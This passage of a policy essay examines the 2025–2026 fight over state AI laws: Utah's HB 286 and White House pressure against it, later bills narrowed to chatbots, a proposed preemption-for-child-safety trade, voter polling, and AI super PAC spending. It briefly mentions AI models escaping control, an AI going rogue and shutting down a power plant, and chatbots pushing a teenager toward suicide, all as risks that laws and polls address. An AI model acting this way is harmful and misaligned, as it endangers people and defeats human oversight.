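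Conservatives had already attacked this distinction. In *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook*, Hodges (2025) compared it to abolishing speed limits on the grounds that the law already forbids violence and negligence.

### Utah's HB 286

The White House had opposed a Republican bill with child safety provisions before the framework appeared. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. Deseret News (2026) reported that some of the state's own AI policy experts immediately worried that his proposals might stifle progress and anger the administration.

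The bill's text, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), puts most of the duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to:

- write, publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks;
- write, publish and follow a child protection plan, if they ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use;
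- publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new model;
- report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell the police or another safety agency within 24 hours if a critical incident threatened lives;
- report every three months on catastrophic risks from models in use inside the company.

The Utah bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk had to come from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without real human oversight, or escaping control. A child safety risk meant that a chatbot might behave toward a minor in a way that would count, if a human did it, as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. The bill set fines of up to $1 million for a first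 violation and $3 million for each later one, and it protected whistleblowers.

The bill let companies choose their own safety measures and release models without Utah's permission, so it was much less restrictive than the "FDA for AI" that Sacks later warned about. Most AI companies had already promised to write safety plans, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, so the extra delay would probably have been small. But Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute, a libertarian group in Utah, told Deseret News that the bill went beyond the California and New York laws and that companies would struggle to comply with the additions. His objection had some basis, since neither the child protection plan nor its reports came from California's law.

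On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Axios reported in *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* that officials had been urging Fiefia for two weeks to drop the bill. According to a source who described the conversations, the officials offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

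The memo gave no reasons, but Cullimore told Deseret News that Utah's earlier AI laws had fitted Trump's priorities because they governed what people do with models, while HB 286 reached "the underlying technology". He thought the better place to protect children was in the products they use. Republicans also used the China argument against the bill, which was partly about children. The Senate president, Stuart Adams, and Mike McKell, who was carrying HB 286 in the Senate, said that a patchwork of state laws could threaten national security in a global AI race.

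### Was it a broken promise?

Toscano made the charge in a Deseret News op-ed. He wrote that the White House had promoted the order as a defense against "woke" blue-state laws and had promised, as a compromise with Trump's own voters, to leave child safety alone. It then "abruptly reneged", he said, by targeting a reliably Republican state first. He urged Utah's legislators to put family, conscience and their constituents above party, and said IFS polling showed that Utah voters supported them. An article in Compact likewise called the blue-state rationale "a canard".

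The Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, spent a few thousand dollars on digital billboards in downtown Salt Lake City to tell Sacks to "stay away from our AI transparency bills". A White House official replied that the administration "has never told a State that it cannot enact child safety protections", according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill*. In early March, 50 Republican state lawmakers from around the country wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon such bills, as Axios reported in *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*.

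By then HB 286 had failed. A committee had approved it unanimously, but House leaders canceled a floor vote in February, and the session ended on March 6 without one. Melissa McKay, the center's policy director, told Axios that the memo had created enough confusion "to doom it".

Toscano's complaint is fair if one takes Sacks at his word. Sacks had promised not to push back on child safety, and the White House then pushed back on a bill that would have made companies plan for how a chatbot might drive a child to suicide. Officials could have asked Fiefia to keep that requirement and drop the rest of the bill, but according to Axios they did not.

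The charge is weaker against the order itself, because its exception applied only to the recommendation to Congress. HB 286 was also only partly a child-safety bill. Its rules on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control had no special connection to children, and if a child-protection section were enough to exempt a whole bill, legislators could shield any AI law by adding one. Toscano openly defended the parts that weren't about child safety, quoting Sacks's admission that there was "a nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control.

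Model Republic goes too far in claiming that HB 286 was everything Sacks had asked for. Its best evidence is that Sacks had praised New York's governor for bringing her state's law closer to SB 53, which was also the model for Fiefia's bill. But Sacks told Hewitt in December that SB 53 was "burdensome in and of itself", and he wanted to prevent a third state from adopting something like it. Still, a Trump supporter could have disagreed with Sacks. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, grouped transparency with child safety as a protection, in contrast to "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

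Fiefia's other bill, HB 438, dealt with chatbots directly. It would have required companion bots to remind young users every hour that they were not talking to a human, and it would have let the state punish chatbots that failed to point suicidal users to a crisis line. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, had said he would move it forward "for sure". It passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. The memo did not mention HB 438, so White House pressure on HB 286 does not fully explain why Utah ended the session without either law.

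### Nebraska and Tennessee

The administration took a different approach that spring to two similar Republican bills, Nebraska's LB 1083 and Tennessee's SB 2171. Both began as transparency measures modeled on those in California and New York. After White House officials spoke to lawmakers in each state, both bills were narrowed to cover only chatbots, Axios reported in *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules*. The Tennessee sponsor, Ken Yager, told a committee on April 7 that he had amended his bill "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. He said it would no longer regulate a company "simply because they are a frontier developer".

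These amendments support Cullimore's explanation. The administration seems to have objected mainly to states regulating frontier developers, and it could tolerate a state law on chatbots for children. The amendments also suggest that "unfixable" was a poor description of HB 286, since Fiefia could have cut it down in the same way. Officials may have learned from the reaction in Utah. Some people involved in the two later states still described the contacts as improper pressure, while the White House called them part of broader talks about the president's priorities.

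By June, states in general were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warnings, ABC News found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### Child-safety law in exchange for preemption

That month the White House offered a deal in which Congress would block state AI laws and in return pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification, according to Stan (2026) in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. The Senate version of KOSA would give online platforms a duty of care toward minors, and NO FAKES concerns unauthorized AI copies of a person's voice or likeness.

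Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, negotiated for the Senate side. Her office ruled out "blanket preemption" of state laws on AI or child safety, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. White House staff also met with conservative advocacy groups and, separately, with companies that reportedly included Apple, Meta, Google and xAI.

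Libertarians disliked both halves of the bargain. Josh Withrow and Adam Thierer argued in the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) that KOSA's duty of care would push platforms to remove lawful speech that might cause harms as vague as "anxiety", with federal officials deciding what counted. They also argued that making app stores check every user's age would violate the First Amendment. In return, they wrote, the industry might get only "Swiss cheese" preemption, which would leave existing state laws in place and add federal ones.

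The free-speech objection to KOSA is serious, because a platform that fears liability will tend to remove too much. The claims made about age checks go beyond what the courts have settled. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify ages. App stores are a harder case, because most of what they offer is lawful for children.

On June 29 the House passed its own child safety package by a wide bipartisan margin, but differences with the Senate's versions left the package's future unclear, PYMNTS reported in *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package* (2026). The chambers disagreed in particular about KOSA, and the House preferred parental controls to a duty of care.

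Joel Thayer, who runs the Digital Progress Institute, judged the package from the child-safety side in *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026). He wrote that it was largely a federal floor and did little about the patchwork of state laws. He favored having federal law displace only the state laws that directly interfere with it. "Broader preemption demands broader federal protections," he wrote. If Congress wanted to take over the whole subject, he thought it should also pass age checks for pornography sites, parental consent for app downloads, KOSA's duty of care and a right to sue chatbot companies. The partial preemption that Thayer found most promising is close to what R Street dismissed as Swiss cheese, so a compromise was unlikely to win over both camps.

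IFS does not seem to have taken a public position on the trade. Zweifel-Keegan does not name it among the groups at the White House meetings, though the Ethics and Public Policy Center, where two co-authors of the 2025 family statement worked, was there. IFS had accepted federal preemption in principle that spring, and the Blackburn draft it praised included KOSA, so it would probably have welcomed the federal half of the trade. The difficulty was what the states would give up, because a trade that spared child-safety laws and preempted rules for frontier developers would have left Utah free to pass HB 438 but not most of HB 286, all of which Toscano had defended.

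## What Republican voters want, and who pays for each campaign

When Toscano urged Utah's legislators to defy the White House, he told them IFS polling showed Utah's voters were on their side. IFS makes the same claim about Republicans across the country. In a September op-ed for Deseret News (2025), IFS writers said that if the party "listened to its own voters, it would not be so confused" about AI.

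IFS surveyed voters on AI policy four times between June 2025 and January 2026. The results are good evidence that Republicans want AI companies held responsible for harm to children. The evidence on preemption is weaker, because people's answers vary greatly with the question.

### Polls on blocking state laws

IFS and the polling company YouGov ran the first survey on June 18, 2025, while the Senate was considering the moratorium. They asked 763 people who voted in 2024 about legislation "that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". IFS's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reports the result and also gives figures for Trump voters. For IFS's *Poll*, published that November, YouGov asked 1,000 voters about adding a similar provision, without the ten-year limit, to "a military spending bill".

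In its own poll on November 26, YouGov (2025) asked 14,928 adults for their view of "the federal government blocking states from passing their own laws" on AI. The wording did not include a time limit or a military bill.

| Poll | Who answered | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, June 2025 | All voters | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| IFS, June 2025 | Trump voters | 23% | 44% | 33% |
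| IFS, November 2025 | All voters | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| IFS, November 2025 | Trump voters | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| YouGov, November 2025 | All adults | 34% | 36% | 30% |

The YouGov row is based on the assumption that the five answers, which drew 14%, 20%, 17%, 19% and 30%, follow the order of the June question, from strong support to strong opposition with "not sure" last. Reversing the order of the support and opposition answers would only swap the totals of 34% support and 36% opposition, so adults were almost evenly divided either way.

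That is far from 3 to 1, even though the same company did the polling in the same month. YouGov included nonvoters, but they can hardly explain the gap. About six in ten adults voted in 2024, so if only 19% of voters supported preemption, more than half of nonvoters would have had to support it for the total to reach 34%. The wording is a more likely cause. IFS described real proposals, but each description gave people another reason to object. Someone could favor a national AI law and still think that ten years is too long, or that AI rules don't belong in a military bill.

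IFS was right that more Trump voters opposed these proposals than supported them. It overstated this in November when it advertised "majorities across parties", since only 43% of Trump voters were opposed and nearly a third had no opinion. A May 2025 survey for Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, supports the first claim. Republicans in that survey opposed the moratorium by 50% to 31% (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*).

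The technology industry got the opposite result by asking a different question. For the trade group TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), Morning Consult asked 1,978 registered voters in late November to choose between "a single national development policy" for AI and "50 individual states mandating their own". The national policy was chosen by 71% and the state policies by 29%. After voters answered questions about China, start-ups and the burden of a thousand state bills, 75% chose the national policy.

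That choice left out the possibility that Congress might block state laws before writing any of its own, which was the main objection to the moratorium. There was also no "not sure" option. TechNet overstated its findings too. It reported that 68% thought state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the question had asked about "national security standards", which few people would expect a local government to set.

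IFS's September 2025 poll had a similar flaw. It asked 2,000 people whether Congress should prioritize stopping state AI laws that "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth" or passing guardrails to protect children from harms such as "addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide". *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reports that 90% chose the guardrails, including 89% of Trump voters. Hardly anyone would put industry growth ahead of preventing child suicide, and Congress could both block state laws and protect children, as the White House proposed in its March 2026 framework. IFS nevertheless counts this survey among its polls showing "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to preemption.

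Other questions in the September poll are more useful because each covered a single policy. Among Trump voters, 88% agreed that families should be able to sue an AI company whose product contributed to serious harm to their child, and 92% wanted companies to have a legal duty to act in their users' best interests. The questions didn't mention costs, which probably raised the numbers, but the support is too broad to come from the wording alone.

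The polls are easier to reconcile than the press releases, because a voter can want one national AI policy and strict protection for children while opposing a law that blocks state AI laws without replacing them.

### Pope Leo against Marc Andreessen

In its largest survey, IFS tried to address the complaint about wording. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 people using a different polling company. They drew a national sample and larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. They say they made every question as neutral as they could, and that some respondents complained the survey favored the AI industry.

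Nationally, 36% of voters chose "a big threat" to describe the future of AI, 35% chose "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". Toscano and Stone then showed people five quotations in random order, without the speakers' names.

Voters agreed most with Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment" and show reverence for life, at 60%. Senator Hawley's claim that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" had 44% agreement. For a passage by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on faster scientific progress, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. Sacks, who wanted to help American companies win by getting "a lot of red tape out of the way", had 35% agreeing and 21% disagreeing. Andreessen had the least agreement, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing with his 2023 statement that AI may be the best thing civilization has created and that developing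 it is a "moral obligation".

The pope's quotation is a weak test because it asks engineers to be good without taking a side on regulation, and Andreessen could agree with it. Hawley's is a better comparison because his claim is harsh and disputable, and it still beat Sacks's by nine points. But Toscano and Stone's conclusion that Americans "are skeptical of accelerationism" is hard to reconcile with Sacks's result, since more people agreed with him than disagreed, and over 40% did neither. Voters seem to reject Andreessen's moral language more than Sacks's policy.

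About 80% of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children, and 62% thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home. Respondents also judged whether a company should face major fines for each of five accidents and crimes. About 70% supported fines when a chatbot persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide or gives instructions to a terrorist, and 69% when an AI system goes rogue and shuts down a power plant. Only 43% supported fines for giving a student wrong answers. Support in the red states was mostly slightly above the national figures, so conservative voters' general dislike of regulation does not seem to extend to these cases.

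### The candidate experiment

People who support a policy may not vote on it, so Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment. They described either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in the respondent's district and gave that candidate one of three positions:

- support for laws making AI companies liable for harms to children;
- support for laws limiting state AI regulation;
- support for faster permits for power plants that serve AI data centers.

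Each person saw one combination and said whether it would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The researchers assigned the party and the position at random, so a difference between the groups' answers can be attributed to what they read. The score for each combination is the share who said "more likely" minus the share who said "less likely."

Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, and Trump voters favored Republicans who did. Republican-aligned voters in red states turned against Republican candidates who backed preemption, while those in blue states favored them. Nationally, Republicans were close to neutral. IFS called the 17 states with the highest Trump vote in 2024 red, the 16 lowest plus Washington, D.C. blue, and the 17 in between purple.

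A plausible reason for this pattern is that a conservative in California may welcome a federal law that overrides the state's own, while one in Tennessee would lose laws that Republicans wrote. Sacks aimed his argument about blue-state overreach at conservatives in red states, but it may appeal mostly to those in blue states.

The pattern is imperfect. Republican-aligned voters in Michigan, a purple state, were among the most hostile to preemption. Florida counts as purple under the 17-state rule, though IFS elsewhere calls it red. The groups may also have been small. If IFS had split its respondents evenly among six versions of the question, two political camps and three kinds of state, each group would have had about 170 people, and a score from 170 people can easily be off by ten points. The blue-state groups were probably even smaller, because IFS took none of its extra state samples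 there.

Respondents were also predicting their own votes for a candidate they knew almost nothing else about. Toscano and Stone advise taking such reports "with a grain of salt". They suggest the danger to Republicans may come in primaries, but the experiment asked about the two parties' 2026 candidates, not a choice between two Republicans.

The Institute for Family Studies' summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, is accurate about preemption and child safety. It is too broad if accelerationism includes building data centers, because faster permits had at most "extremely modest negative effects" among red-state Republicans. Its claim that accelerationism is a "political loser for Republicans" holds for preemption in red states but not for the party as a whole. The report's statement that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners" conflicts with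 its finding about Republicans in blue states.

### Two campaign organizations

By the time IFS published the survey, the other side was preparing to spend heavily on the elections. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million from backers including a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, and Fortune (2025) expected it to follow Sacks's position on regulation.

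The network has an arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It also has a nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). In Florida, where DeSantis wanted the state to regulate AI, the network gave money to a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor (WYSU, 2026).

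The conservative opposition organized later. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn writes that conservative AI policy was "virtually non-existent" until recently and that a couple of dozen people or more now work on it. He recalls that many of them came together in a Signal group in the summer of 2025 to fight the moratorium. On March 23, 2026, three days after the White House published its framework, some of them launched the Alliance for a Better Future. Littlejohn, who co-wrote the 2025 family statement and now works at the think tank American Compass, chairs its policy council. IFS has a seat, as do the American Principles Project, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and others, according to The Daily Signal.

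Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reported that the Alliance planned to spend at least $10 million on lobbying and advertising in 2026. That is a large sum for think tanks but small compared with Leading the Future's budget. Most of the election money against Leading the Future came from another network, Public First, which supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

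### What the midterms showed

The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost in November to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side supported by AI and cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the next morning.

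The results can't show that AI policy caused this, even though it looks like the punishment IFS predicted. Democrats won both chambers, so Republicans in close races were losing for many reasons. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those the pro-regulation side supported. White's count also includes cryptocurrency money, which candidates attracted for reasons unrelated to AI.

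Voters were angry about data centers, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits that anger with helping Democrats in key races. But it is different from opposition to preemption. In January, IFS had found that faster power permits hardly mattered to Republicans. Either Republicans changed their minds as electricity bills and construction became local issues, or the voters who rejected data centers were mostly Democrats and independents.

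Republican primaries in red states would be a better test of the experiment, but the evidence from them is thin. Fiefia, the sponsor of HB 286, won his race for the Utah Senate in June after months of publicly defying the White House and attacking AI money. On the same day Blake Moore, a Utah congressman, defeated a challenger who had tried to make his position on a huge data center a central issue. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded only that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic". The results support that claim, which is weaker than IFS's.

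Leading the Future's own conduct may reveal more about Republican voters than the results do. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who went on to win the Republican nomination for Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and praised investment in technology to "defeat China", but did not explicitly mention artificial intelligence.

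The network grew more cautious after June, when it spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary. Bores lost, but the winner also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October only 5% of direct spending by the AI super PACs had gone to contested general elections. A group confident that voters shared its views would probably have spent more on those races.

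### The funding charge

Sacks says that effective altruists finance the opposition. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its richest donors fund research and advocacy on the danger that AI could cause a catastrophe. Sacks has made the charge about AI critics in general and about an advocacy group called Humans First. If he is right, people with quite different politics have paid for some of what looks like a conservative revolt.

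IFS has taken money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with similar concerns that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The nonprofit lists a $550,000 grant to IFS for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI". Its grant notice, *Institute for Family Studies* (2026), gives the purpose as guiding AI development "to protect human and family interests". The Future of Life Institute shares effective altruists' fear of an AI catastrophe, but it is a separate organization, so the grant fits Sacks's charge only loosely.

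The dates also suggest that the grant did not create IFS's position. Toscano was hearing from worried mothers in 2019, and he helped write the family statement of January 2025. IFS was polling against the moratorium in June 2025, 13 months before the Future of Life Institute published the grant on July 17, 2026. The Future of Life Institute does not give the date of the award, so the money may have arrived somewhat earlier.

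The grant may have changed what IFS emphasizes without changing what it believes, and this version of the charge is harder to dismiss. IFS began with screens, pornography and chatbots. By early 2026 it was polling voters about rogue AI systems and terrorists, and Toscano was defending the parts of HB 286 that dealt with catastrophic risk. These subjects are closer to the Future of Life Institute's work than to the study of marriage. IFS may have come to them through the politics of the Utah bill or because it needed allies, and the timing doesn't show which. The Alliance plans to spend at least 18 times as much as IFS's half-million-dollar grant, so the identity of the Alliance's donors matters more to Sacks's charge than the grant does.

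The same test applies to the other side, whose donors have a more direct financial interest. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to Stan, for a total of about 90 times the grant to IFS. Lighter rules could make their firm's investments more valuable, whereas the Future of Life Institute does not stand to profit if IFS wins.

Andreessen was arguing for speed two years before the super PAC existed, so he very likely believes what he says. But a16z says it defends small start-ups against rules that only large companies can afford, and it funds the super PAC alongside the president of OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers. A law that moves responsibility from developers to the people who misuse their models would benefit both a16z and OpenAI.

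Sacks's position was more delicate because he was making policy. Toscano and Stone call him a "billionaire AI investor". In November 2025 The New York Times reported that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. White House ethics waivers allowed him to work on AI policy while keeping some of his holdings. His spokeswoman denied he had a conflict of interest and said government service had cost him money.

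The figure of 449 is probably an exaggerated measure of the problem, since almost any software company now has some tie to AI and many of the stakes may be small. But Sacks was helping to decide which state laws the federal government would attack while he owned parts of companies that those laws might affect. His investments don't make his case for one rulebook wrong, any more than the grant makes Toscano's case against it wrong, but they do make it difficult for him to dismiss his critics by asking who pays them.
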